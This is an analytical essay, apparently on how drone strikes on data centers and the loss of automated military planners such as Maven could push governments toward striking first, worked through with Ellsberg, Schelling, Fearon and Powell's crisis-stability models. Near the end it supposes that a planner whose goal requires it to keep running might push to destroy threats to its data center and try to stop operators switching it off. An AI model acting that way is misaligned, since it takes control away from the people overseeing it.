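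The Russian government responded with a decree from President Vladimir Putin that requires private data centers to set aside 10 percent of their capacity for Russian information services that the state designates. Owners can keep using this capacity until a government subcommission calls for it, and then have 24 hours to hand it over. But little of it may be free. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* cites estimates that customers already occupy nearly 90 percent of the country's cloud resources and that Moscow has only about 50 megawatts of unused data-center capacity. Some Russian companies began looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

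A 24-hour rule of this kind, if it works, would cut a military planner's outage from months to about a day, less time than any repair crew would need. The reserved machines would need the right chips, and the army would need a current copy of its software and data. There are no reports that Russia has used the reserve for military planning.

Russia has continued its own attacks. On 22 November its defense ministry said drones had hit the server rooms of another Ukrainian provider, MKM Telecom, as well as two substations, at 330 and 110 kilovolts, according to Interfax's *ВС РФ поразили в тыловых районах Украины объекты НПЗ, помещения подстанций, дата-центр*. If the claim is accurate, Russia attacked computers and high-voltage equipment in the same wave, though the ministry did not say that the substations fed the data center. On the night of 2 December, drones struck a data center in Dnipro.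 The ministry said Ukraine had used it to process intelligence and satellite images. Nobody had disclosed the extent of the damage when CNews reported the strike.

### The missing military evidence

If the Russian ministry's description of the Dnipro site is right, that strike hit close to the start of the planning chain, where sensor data is turned into a picture of the battlefield, but no published account shows that a Ukrainian headquarters planned more slowly or worse afterwards. Published accounts of the other cases don't show such an effect on planning either. The measured effects are on payments, taxis, maps, email, advertising and customers' files. *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026), from LB.ua, a Ukrainian outlet with every reason to play up the results, lists payments, logistics, online services and information security in its summary.

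One disputed episode hints at why military effects may be hard to find. After the Yandex strikes, President Volodymyr Zelensky suggested that Russian bot accounts on social media had become less active. Others soon challenged this, and Tom's Hardware reported that the bot network had moved to data centers the drones had not hit. Bots are easier to move than a planner tied to classified data, because they need little computing and no secrecy clearance. But an army that expected attacks would presumably have prepared to move its planner, as MiroHost prepared for its own move, and outsiders would not see whether the move had worked.

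Most of the sites were commercial, and US rules on where military data may be stored make it doubtful that any US planning ran at the ones in the Gulf. A purpose-built military data center might have its own air defenses and a cleared backup, which would make a planner there harder to disable than these sites were. But it might also have far fewer alternative sites than Amazon or Yandex, in which case the planner would stay down longer.

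None of these strikes started a war. Iran attacked the AWS sites only after American and Israeli forces had killed its leader, and Russia and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years before either began hitting the other's data centers. A government already at war risks some extra retaliation when it sends a few drones at a data center, as Russia found out within about two weeks. A government at peace would have to accept starting a war if it did the same to protect its own planner.

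## What an armed force loses when its planner fails

An air force that loses its automated planner keeps all its bombers but directs them more slowly or less well. The harm depends on how long the outage lasts and what replaces the planner.

Fallback planning is what staff, smaller models or stored plans can still provide once the main planner is gone. An army whose officers plan nearly as well as its machine would lose little if the machine were attacked, however exposed the machine is. Suppose a force strikes 340 targets a day with its planner and 170 without it. A ten-day outage then delays 1,700 strikes. The force can still hit bridges and factories afterwards, but it may never again find a missile launcher that moves every night.

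### Maven in the Iran campaign

Most public evidence about automated planners concerns the Maven Smart System, which the American data-analysis company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how officers use it. AI models label possible targets in drone and satellite images. When an officer selects a target, the software compares the aircraft and weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel. The officer then orders the strike from the same screen. Since late 2024, staff have been able to use Claude to ask questions about the data in ordinary language.

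In the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's count for the first 38 days as more than 13,000 targets, an average of about 340 a day. These included over 2,000 targets for command and control, 1,500 for air defense and 1,450 in industry.

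People still approved the strikes. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target, and a weapons specialist and a lawyer review the options before planners turn them into orders. Klare reports a worry that approval may become a formality as officers get less time for each target. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. A preliminary assessment found that US intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, though a fence had separated it from the base for roughly a decade. Officials blamed human error more than new technology. Even careful approval does little to preserve officers' own planning skill, because they get no practice in making plans while they spend the day approving them.

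The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed (Al-Monitor, 2026), so outsiders can only estimate how much of the pace came from it. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put it at more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two figures must use different baselines, and the lower one is the better guide to fallback planning because staffs ran a large air campaign in 2003 without such a system.

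Targeting without AI takes far more people. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using the AI system Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had more than 2,000. A headquarters that lost such a system would presumably need about 2,000 more people to go back to the old way of working.

Planning may not have limited the campaign after the opening days. By the third week US forces had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, says the program has raised targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. If that is right, Maven could supply at least ten times as many targets as the forces were hitting, and the limit was probably aircraft, munitions or a shortage of targets worth attacking. At that stage Maven could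 have run at a tenth of its speed without reducing the number of strikes much.

### How deep the dependence goes

The Pentagon's rules push its staffs to rely on AI more. Its *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 requires them to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules that aren't required by statute. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the deadline. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum also required models to be reliable, but didn't assign an office or any money to ensure reliability.

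Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). From 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorized personnel at every level of command (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise*). An officer can have an account and still manage well without Maven, so the replacement of older tools is better evidence of dependence. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems and that the most successful organizations have changed how they operate instead of automating what they did before. Those organizations may have no working procedure to return to if Maven fails.

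The Pentagon began losing part of a planner in March 2026, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from Pentagon work in a dispute over limits on Claude's use. He allowed six months to phase them out. An official had already conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because its competitors were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

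Air Force Times (2026) reported that some staff then went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Others delayed, hoping for a settlement, and forces fighting Iran kept using Claude. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because its automated tasks relied on Anthropic's coding tool. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. But in late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute.

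The staffs had months of notice and working machines, so the ban shows little about the first hours after a sudden loss. It suggests that replacing a model can take many months even with no enemy interfering, although a government at war could waive some of the certification. The ban also affected only one component of Maven, and losing the whole system would be much worse. Defense One argues that Claude is an add-on, because Maven was combining data and assessing strike damage before language models existed.

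### The DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), that compared AI tools with its own battle staffs. After the first trial, the Air Force said AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

In the second trial, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build AI tools that match weapons to targets. Staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general on the project says that not all the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*,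 the Air Force's own account, says the tools were as accurate as people. It mentions one case in which 70 percent of recommendations were valid and a single adjustment would have raised the share above 90 percent.

Somebody has to check the plans for subtle errors. If an officer needs two minutes for each, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three plans.

In the third trial in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, staff and the tools each had to produce complete courses of action, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. The American, Canadian and British staff took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable.

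These are the most favorable published figures for machine planning, but they exaggerate the gap between machines and people. The Air Force compared the best of several tools with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also reports that the organizers deliberately chose problems outside the staff's normal training, gave them about 20 pages to study beforehand, and put them under time pressure. For secrecy, the staff worked with unclassified approximations of the data they knew. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data in advance so that its software could read it, and an enemy is unlikely to allow time for that in a war. The colonel in charge said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

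Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If each step took a staff 19 minutes, the whole plan would take a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save 7 percent of that time. A planner that speeds up every step would save far more, but the DASH trials didn't test one.

### What makes the gap wider or narrower

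Nobody seems to have measured how quickly military staffs lose the ability to plan by hand. There is reason to expect it to happen within a few years, because American officers usually change posts every two or three years, and a headquarters that stops practising may soon have nobody who has ever planned without the machine. Staffs may first lose tedious skills such as gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such tools his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Officers who lose Maven would have to gather the data themselves, and many won't know which office holds it.

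The loss depends as much on the enemy's speed as on the staff's skill. Suppose officers need four hours to revise a plan and the machine needs ten minutes. Both are fast enough against an enemy who rearranges his forces twice a day. If he does so every hour, the officers' plan is out of date before they finish it, while the machine's is still useful for most of the hour. An enemy with a working planner is more likely to move at that pace. If he loses his planner too, both sides must rely on their staffs, and the side that has practised more has the advantage.

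Forces can reduce the loss by rehearsing without the planner, though this takes time and is less convenient. The DASH results may also understate what a practised staff can do, because the participants worked on unfamiliar problems.

### How long a stored plan lasts

A planner that fails on the first day of a war has already planned the opening strikes. Orders for the next day or two may also exist, because American air staffs traditionally start preparing a day's missions about 72 hours ahead. The loss starts to harm the force when the enemy does something those plans don't allow for.

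A stored plan assumes, for example, that a bridge is standing, that an enemy air-defense battery is where it was yesterday, and that a friendly tanker aircraft can reach its station. As an invented example, suppose a plan rests on ten such conditions, each with a 95 percent chance of holding through any given day. The probability that all ten still hold is 60 percent after one day, 21 percent after three days, and 3 percent after a week. A plan can often still work when one condition fails, but the enemy will try to break the conditions that matter most.

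Plans against fixed targets last longer. A list of factories may be nearly as good after a month as on the day the staff wrote it. But the school in Minab shows that a record can become badly wrong if nobody updates it, even when the building hasn't moved.

An automated planner can also write many alternative plans in advance, for use if it is lost. In the second DASH trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. That is enough to cover all 243 sequences open to an enemy who has three choices at each of five turns, but ten turns would produce 59,049 sequences. Stored plans can therefore guide a force through the first few exchanges, if someone has checked them and can find the right one, but not through a long campaign.

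### Slow service and corrupted output

A damaged planner may keep running with less computing power, probably when demand is highest. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that peak daily use of Maven's language models rose by 4,425 percent during the Iran campaign, to about 45 times its earlier level. Stanley said his biggest fear was whether the Pentagon could keep up. But losing half the computing power need not halve the planner's value, because many of the 100,000 users do routine work and commanders could cut them off to reserve the remaining machines for urgent operations.

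Corrupted output is harder to deal with. If an enemy feeds a planner false data or alters its software, the planner keeps running but gives wrong answers. Leaders who think the planner is working have no reason to act before they lose it, but they may follow its bad advice. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Tampering may not have caused that mistake, but an enemy could try to cause one like it.

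Such an intrusion can last for months. Hackers entered Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, in early 2026, and the Air Force discovered them only in the autumn, while upgrading the system. According to Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, the hackers reached the control plane, the software that manages the rest of the platform. Cloud One hosts a system that combines air-defense radar data from across North America and another that tracks munitions at more than 200 sites. There is no public evidence that the hackers changed any data. A person familiar with the incident, cited in Republic World's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System*, called it a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical systems.

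The discovery of the breach disrupted Cloud One. Personnel could no longer update applications, some users lost their administrator rights, and the Air Force paused the transfer of further software to the platform. In DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said that nobody can recover from an attack they haven't noticed. If leaders discovered a similar breach in their planner during a crisis, they would have to choose between switching it off and trusting plans that an enemy might have influenced. But they would have little reason to rush to use the planner before losing it, because they couldn't trust its plans.

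### Would the loss be crippling?

IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief called uninterrupted service from Grok, xAI's chatbot, a matter of paramount national security. In Ma (2026), *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, the retired general David Deptula, arguing for more data centers, warns that a shortage of computing and data storage could be "catastrophic". Jones, a lecturer on war at Newcastle University, made a narrower claim to Fortune (2026), that without AI the opening strikes on Iran would have been impossible, or almost impossible, "to do in that way". He did not address how well the United States could have fought in some other way.

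People can plan a major war without an automated planner like Maven, as American and allied forces did in 2003, when they reached Baghdad in about three weeks. But Iraq was a weak opponent, and the planners had more than a year to prepare. They also had the large staffs and older systems that Maven has since replaced. The invasion therefore doesn't prove that a headquarters built around Maven could plan a major war the day after losing it.

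On 17 November 2026 the internal network of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, went down after a software update, which was a small test of how secret organizations cope with failure. The agency told most employees to stay away from its headquarters. A former senior official said that analysis and reporting might suffer but that staff would find ways to meet the most urgent needs, and called the outage "alarming, but likely not crippling", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*. The agency had backup networks and was not fighting a war.

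The same outage would harm an army under attack more than the army that struck first. The attacker starts with a rehearsed plan and can manage without its planner for the first few days. The defender has to work out what is happening and move its forces to respond, and stored plans are least useful for this.

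## When the expected loss makes striking first the better choice

An outage on both sides harms the attacker less than the defender, so a government that fears losing its automated planner may gain by striking first. But striking first also risks starting a war that might never have happened. Whether the gain outweighs the risk depends largely on how likely the enemy is to attack. RAND had a formula for this problem by 1960.

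### Ellsberg's critical risk

The formula comes from *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) by Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist. In his model, the United States and the Soviet Union each choose between launching an all-out nuclear attack and waiting. For either government, W is the value of continued peace, F is the value of a war it starts, and S is the value of a war the enemy starts. Theoutcomes also depend on p, its estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack within a certain period if the government waits.

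Striking yields F. Waiting yields W if the enemy stays quiet and S if he attacks, so on average it is worth (1 − p)W + pS. Striking is the better choice when F is larger than this average, which happens when

p > (W − F) / (W − S)

Ellsberg called the ratio on the right the critical risk. Its numerator is what a state loses by starting a war when it could have had peace, and its denominator is how much worse than peace an enemy attack would be. If going first brings no advantage, F equals S and the ratio is 1, so even a government certain of being attacked gains nothing by striking. As the advantage of going first grows, a state can be less certain of an attack and still do better by striking.

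An invented example shows how an exposed planner changes the ratio. Suppose peace is worth 0, a war the state starts is worth −60, and a war the enemy starts is worth −70. Losing the planner normally subtracts another 30.

| What happens to the planner | War the state starts | War the enemy starts | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It survives, whoever attacks first | −60 | −70 | 0.86 |
| It survives only if the state attacks first | −60 | −100 | 0.60 |
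| The enemy destroys it, whoever attacks first | −90 | −100 | 0.90 |
| The enemy destroys it, whoever attacks first, but the state's opening attack has already used most of its value | −70 | −100 | 0.70 |

If the enemy will destroy a government's automated planner in any war, the government will be slightly more cautious than if the enemy could not reach the planner. Losing the planner makes war worse by the same amount whichever side strikes first, so peace becomes more attractive. Exposure therefore gives the government a reason to attack only if striking first would protect the planner or let the government use it before the enemy destroys it.

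The planner's exposure adds to the pressure to strike first only if its loss after striking first, divided by its loss after being struck, is smaller than the critical risk for a safe planner. In the example, that risk is 0.86 and the loss after being struck is 30 points. The loss after striking first must therefore be below about 26 points (0.86 × 30), which means a first strike has to save a little more than 4 points.

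### Protecting the planner or using it first

To protect its planner, a state would have to destroy enough of the missiles, drones and hackers that threaten it. That would be hard against an enemy like Iran or Ukraine, since a handful of cheap drones was enough to shut down a data center. If a first strike only reduces the chance of losing the planner from 100 to 80 percent, the expected loss after striking first is 24 instead of 30, and the critical risk is 0.84, barely below the 0.86 for a safe planner. The pressure to strike first is much greater if the threat comes from a few large missile launchers whose positions the state knows.

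Using the planner first is easier, because the state only has to attack while the planner still works. The opening attack uses up a smaller share of the planner's value in a longer war. In a war of a few days, it may account for most of what the planner can contribute. If the state expects to fight for months, the opening may use up only 5 of the 30 points, in which case the critical risk is 0.85, almost the same as for a safe planner.

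Unlike a bomber, a planner can also produce work that remains usable after it is destroyed. A state that waits can store plans for a counterattack. If these reduced the harm of losing the planner to an enemy attack from 30 to 20, the critical risk in the table's last row would rise from 0.70 to 0.78. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because stored plans are least useful to a side that has just been surprised.

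The critical risk also depends on the value of peace. Ellsberg listed events that could make waiting less attractive even if neither side's weapons changed, including losses in a limited war, a decline in prestige and uprisings at home. If such events reduce W from 0 to −30, the critical risk falls from 0.86 to 0.75 when the planner is safe, and from 0.60 to 0.43 when only striking first saves it. A threat to the planner that would not lead a government to war in a quiet year might therefore weigh heavily in its decision if it were already losing a smaller war.

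Ellsberg also cared about the margin by which waiting beats striking. In the example, at an attack chance of 0.30, waiting is worth −21 if the planner is safe and −30 if only a first strike saves it. Striking is worth −60, so the government should wait in either case, but the planner's vulnerability shrinks the margin from 39 to 30. Ellsberg wanted a wide margin because the other side's estimates might be mistaken or change suddenly, and because a government might act on impulse or lose control of its subordinates. He expected leaders to take more care over false alarms and unauthorized actions when attacking looked much worse than waiting.

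He applied the method to the exposed missiles in Europe that Wohlstetter had criticized and found that they would lower both sides' critical risks, because the Soviets would have more to fear from waiting and the Americans would have more to gain from striking first. An automated planner that is very good at organizing a surprise attack but would not survive one would have much the same effect.

### When both governments are calculating

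Ellsberg's p is one government's estimate of what another will do, and the other government is making its own estimate of the first. He noted that the interaction between these estimates matters most when both governments' critical risks are low.

In Schelling's first model, each player gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A player who attacks by surprise gets h, and the victim gets −h. With these payoffs, peace holds as long as each player's chance of attacking without good reason, P, stays below 1 − h.

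With h at 0.5, the limit is 0.5. Two players who each have a 0.2 chance of attacking without good reason still choose peace, although the risk reduces the value of peace to each from 1 to 0.64. If one player's chance rises to 0.8, the other attacks in self-defense. The unreliable player expects this and attacks deliberately, so both end up with 0.

If each side has an exposed planner and this raises h from 0.5 to 0.7, the limit falls to 0.3. Two governments with a 0.4 chance each would have stayed at peace when h was 0.5, but now both attack for certain, even though neither has become more reckless. This result depends on how often an attack achieves surprise. If it does so only half the time, the limit is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, and the same two governments stay at peace.

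Schelling also gave a more general rule, under which a player should wait as long as the odds of an enemy attack, P/(1 − P), are smaller than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting. If a strike yields the same result whether or not the enemy was about to attack, this is Ellsberg's threshold written as odds. In the planner example, the loss from wrongly attacking is 60. The loss from wrongly waiting is only 10 if the planner is safe, so leaders need odds of more than six to one before they strike. If only a first strike saves the planner, the loss from wrongly waiting is 40, and odds of more than three to two are enough.

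Schelling modeled layers of suspicion by having the players take turns, with each turn representing another round of "he thinks that I think". The extra rounds added nothing to these odds. Either a player already had enough reason to attack or no player did. Without an alarm system, fear built up gradually only when he assumed that people shoot out of nervousness and that each man's nervousness depends on the other's.

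A simplified example shows how such fear could carry a government past its critical risk. Suppose each government starts with a 20 percent chance of attacking, then adds to that 20 percent half of its estimate of the chance that the other will attack. Each government's chance of attacking rises to 30 percent, then 35, and levels off at 40. If each adds seven-tenths instead of half, the chance levels off at about 67 percent. Both levels are below the critical risk of 86 percent for a government whose planner is safe. But the critical risk is 60 percent for a government that can save its planner only by striking first, so the stronger reaction would also give that government a calculated reason to attack.

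The political scientist Robert Powell disputed that reciprocal fear of this kind could arise between rational adversaries. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) analyzed games that stay completely stable even though each side would do better by striking first than second. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on the first-strike advantage, which is only one of several factors that determine whether a crisis is stable. His objection is persuasive for two calm governments with good information, but less so for tired officials who are watching the other side disperse its aircraft.

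### The Kent–Thaler index

By the late 1980s, RAND analysts were applying the same comparison to whole nuclear arsenals. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared the losses from striking first with the losses from waiting and risking an enemy first strike. It used the term "first-strike stability" for a condition close to crisis stability.

The index that grew out of this work is a product of two ratios. Let C₁ be a state's cost if it goes first and C₂ its cost if it goes second, and mark the rival's costs with a prime. The index is then

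(C₁ / C₂) × (C₁′ / C₂′)

A value near 1 means neither side saves much by going first, and a low value means at least one does. If peace has a value of zero, each ratio equals Ellsberg's critical risk. Two states that both matched the planner example would score 0.73 if their planners were safe, 0.36 if each could save its planner only by striking first, and 0.81 if both planners would be lost in any war.

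However, multiplying the ratios hides each state's own critical risk. A score of 0.36 may describe two states with a critical risk of 0.60 each, or one state at 0.36 facing a rival with no reason to strike first. The second case is probably more dangerous. The index also leaves out the value of peace, so it would not change if a government began losing a smaller war.

In *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, Gregory Canavan (2001), a physicist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, analyzed the losses from a sequence of moves. He counted both the damage a state suffers and the damage it fails to inflict, so even doing nothing carries a loss. He set that loss at 0.38 for two moderately aggressive states, each with 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 that can survive an attack. As the states add warheads to their vulnerable missiles, the loss from going first falls and the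 loss from going second rises. At three warheads per missile, the index is about 0.4. At about three and a half, going first carries no more loss than doing nothing.

At five warheads, a government's expected loss is 0.33 if it strikes first and 0.74 if it strikes second. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.38, only slightly more than striking first, so that comparison alone gives the government little reason to start a nuclear war. But it expects its rival to make the same comparison and strike if given the chance, so it weighs 0.33 against 0.74 instead. Canavan warned that a government can't measure its rival's expected losses precisely and may strike because it has misjudged them.

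Uncertainty about who will get to strike first reduces the pressure to attack. If each side has an even chance, its expected loss at five warheads is about 0.54, well above the loss from doing nothing, so neither wants to try. A side would try only if it were more than 88 percent sure of going first. A fast automated planner might make a government that confident, since it shortens the time needed to prepare an attack. A government that doubted whether its planner would survive the crisis would be less confident.

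Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of 1988, and Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, called first-strike stability robust. The earlier study also found that cutting the number of weapons does little for stability, and may reduce it, because the types of weapons and how they are based matter more. The number of data centers running an automated planner is likewise likely to matter less than how they are based, because a state with two data centers that one attack can destroy has little more reason to wait than a state with one.

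### Would rational planners find a way to avoid the war?

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments with competent planners should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) agreed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, but he identified obstacles that could stop rational states from reaching one, including a large enough first-strike advantage.

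Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, and A's share is x. If A attacks first, it wins everything with probability p_f. If B attacks first, A wins with the lower probability p_s. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. A will keep the peace only if its share is worth at least as much as attacking, which means x must be at least p_f − c_A. B will keep the peace only if x is no more than p_s + c_B. A share that satisfies both exists only if

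p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B

In words, the advantage of going first, measured in the chance of winning, must not exceed the two sides' combined costs of war.

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, and war would inflict losses of 0.10 on each side, whoever wins. A wins with probability 0.60 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. The difference of 0.15 is smaller than the combined losses of 0.20, so any share for A between 0.50 and 0.55 keeps the peace. Now suppose each side acquires a planner that the other can destroy by striking first, and destroying it raises the attacker's chance of winning by 0.05. A's chances become 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.40 if B does. The difference of 0.25 now exceeds the combined losses, and no division keeps the peace, because A would need at least 0.55 to refrain from attacking and B would concede no more than 0.50.

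If only A's planner is exposed, and A can save it by striking first, A's chances of winning are 0.60 if it attacks first and 0.40 if it is attacked, and the only possible division is 0.50. If A loses its planner whoever attacks, both chances fall by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.40. The range of possible divisions is then as wide as at the start, but it runs from 0.45 to 0.50. A has to accept a worse deal because its planner is exposed, yet the exposure gives neither side a new reason to attack. Ellsberg's formula led to much the same conclusion.

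Even when the bargaining range has closed, both states would prefer many peaceful divisions to war, but neither can trust the other not to attack by surprise. Fearon compared them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help the gunslingers, because the victim of a betrayal is dead and can't retaliate. States are somewhat better off if the first attack can destroy only a planner, because the victim still has its weapons and can punish the attacker later. This gives the attacker some reason to hold back.

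The condition applies only if going first improves a state's chance of winning. A first strike that only reduces the attacker's losses narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept but doesn't eliminate it. Fearon also considered technology that makes total victory and total defeat more likely without improving either side's average odds. That can make war less attractive to states that care mainly about survival. Fighting without a planner might also make these extreme outcomes more likely, so losing one could frighten a government into caution.

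Fearon doubted that the extreme case, in which no settlement can hold, explains many real wars. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements and so makes other causes of war more dangerous. Years of peace would be less reassuring about automated planners because the technology is changing so quickly. A gap of 0.15 last year may be 0.25 after both armies have reorganized around their planners and let their manual skills decline.

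Secrecy is one of those other causes. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army's recent improvements, but it couldn't prove its strength to the Russians without giving away how it meant to fight. An automated planner would make such proof even harder, because a state can hardly show its rival an excellent war plan, or reveal where its backup planner is, without making the plan or the backup less useful. Two governments with very capable planners may therefore still disagree badly about who would win.

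### Attacking before the advantage disappears

The same reasoning applies to preventive attacks, in which no enemy attack is imminent. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces both preemptive and preventive wars to large, rapid shifts in power, which make it impossible to trust that an agreement made today will be kept. Losing a planner might cause such a shift if armies depend on their planners as heavily as the Pentagon seems to hope they will.

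Fearon's preventive-war model shows how this could work. Suppose B now has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, but next year, as its planner's chips wear out and A's planner improves, that chance will fall to 40 percent and stay there. The disputed issue yields 1 a year, and each later year counts for 10 percent less than the one before, so the total is worth 10. Fighting lowers B's payoff by 1. If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5. If it waits, the most A can offer is everything this year, worth 1. From next year A will leave B only 0.3 a year, because B could get no more by fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.7, so B attacks.

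If B's chances were to fall only to 55 percent, waiting could be worth 5.05, and peace would be possible. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it has no reason to fear an attack. A can't reassure B by promising to be generous, because nothing would hold A to the promise. A could avoid the war by limiting its own growth, for example by accepting a cap on its planner's computing power, but B would have to be able to check that A was keeping to the cap.

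Powell also describes a reason to fight that doesn't depend on changing odds. A state may decide that permanently maintaining the forces needed to deter an attack would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat once. Air defenses around every data center a planner might need would be expensive, and the state would have to keep them manned for as long as the rival had drones.

### Misjudged odds, other options and nuclear retaliation

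All these calculations depend on probabilities that leaders have to guess. Suppose they think an enemy attack is 10 percent likely, and then receive a warning from a sensor that detects 90 percent of real attack preparations but also gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there are none. They should raise the chance of attack to 50 percent, which is below the critical risk of 60 percent. If a second warning comes from an independent sensor of the same quality, the chance rises to 90 percent. But if it is the first sensor's reading passed on by another headquarters, the chance is still 50 percent, and leaders who count the same reading twice may start a war by mistake. A low critical risk makes such errors more dangerous because a smaller overestimate is enough to make striking first look like the better choice.

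The choice between striking and waiting also leaves out many options. Ellsberg intended "wait" to stand for either a typical alternative to attacking or the best one available. A government worried about its planner could move it, copy it, or negotiate. Suppose the state in the example can move its planner to safety, at a loss of 5 whether or not war comes. Waiting is then worth −5 in peace and −75 if the enemy attacks, and the critical risk rises from 0.60 to 0.79. The government may also be able to wait a day and decide again with better information, which a model of a single decision leaves out.

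If the rival has nuclear weapons, the planner's value may barely affect the decision. Suppose an all-out nuclear war would cost the state 1,000 if it struck first and 1,010 if it didn't. The critical risk is then 0.99. If the state would also lose a planner worth 30 unless it struck first, the critical risk falls only to 0.96. Powell recognizes in the earlier article that a preemptive attack might seem the least of evils even when terrible retaliation is unavoidable, but only if war already looks likely enough.

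Suppose a conventional attack on a nuclear-armed rival has a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, which would be a loss of 1,000. That adds 50 to the expected loss from striking first in the planner example, raising it to 110, which is more than the 100 from being struck. Waiting is then better even if the state is certain that the enemy will attack. But if a war the enemy starts would carry the same 5 percent risk, the expected loss from being struck rises to 150 and the critical risk is 0.73. Nuclear weapons therefore deter a government from striking first most when it believes that doing so would itself make nuclear war more likely.

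## How a planner's own reasoning can favour early action

An exposed automated planner can lead a government to act early in three ways, and only one of them involves anything like self-preservation.

In the simplest case, a commander fears losing the planner and orders an attack while it still works. This decision does not depend on the planner's output, which may contain no estimate of the danger and may even recommend waiting.

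A planner can also forecast the loss of the data center it runs on. If it calculates that the later stages of a long campaign will go badly without it, it may recommend a shorter campaign that starts sooner. The planner accounts for the data center as it would for a bridge or a tanker fleet, which the plan also needs and the enemy may also destroy.

A planner whose goal requires it to keep running may recommend destroying the missiles that threaten its data center, even when that contributes little to the war effort. It may also try to stop its operators from switching it off.

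### A fast plan and a slow plan

An invented example shows how a forecast of loss can favor haste. A planner compares two plans. The fast one yields 50 points now. The slow one yields 80 points after ten days if the planner survives to keep revising it, and nothing if it doesn't. Call the loss rate q, the probability per day that the planner is put out of action. The slow plan is then worth

80 × (1 − q)¹⁰

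At a loss rate of 1 percent, the planner has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten days, and the slow plan is worth 72. At 5 percent, the chance falls to 60 percent and the slow plan is worth 48, less than the fast plan. The two plans are worth the same at a loss rate of about 4.6 percent.

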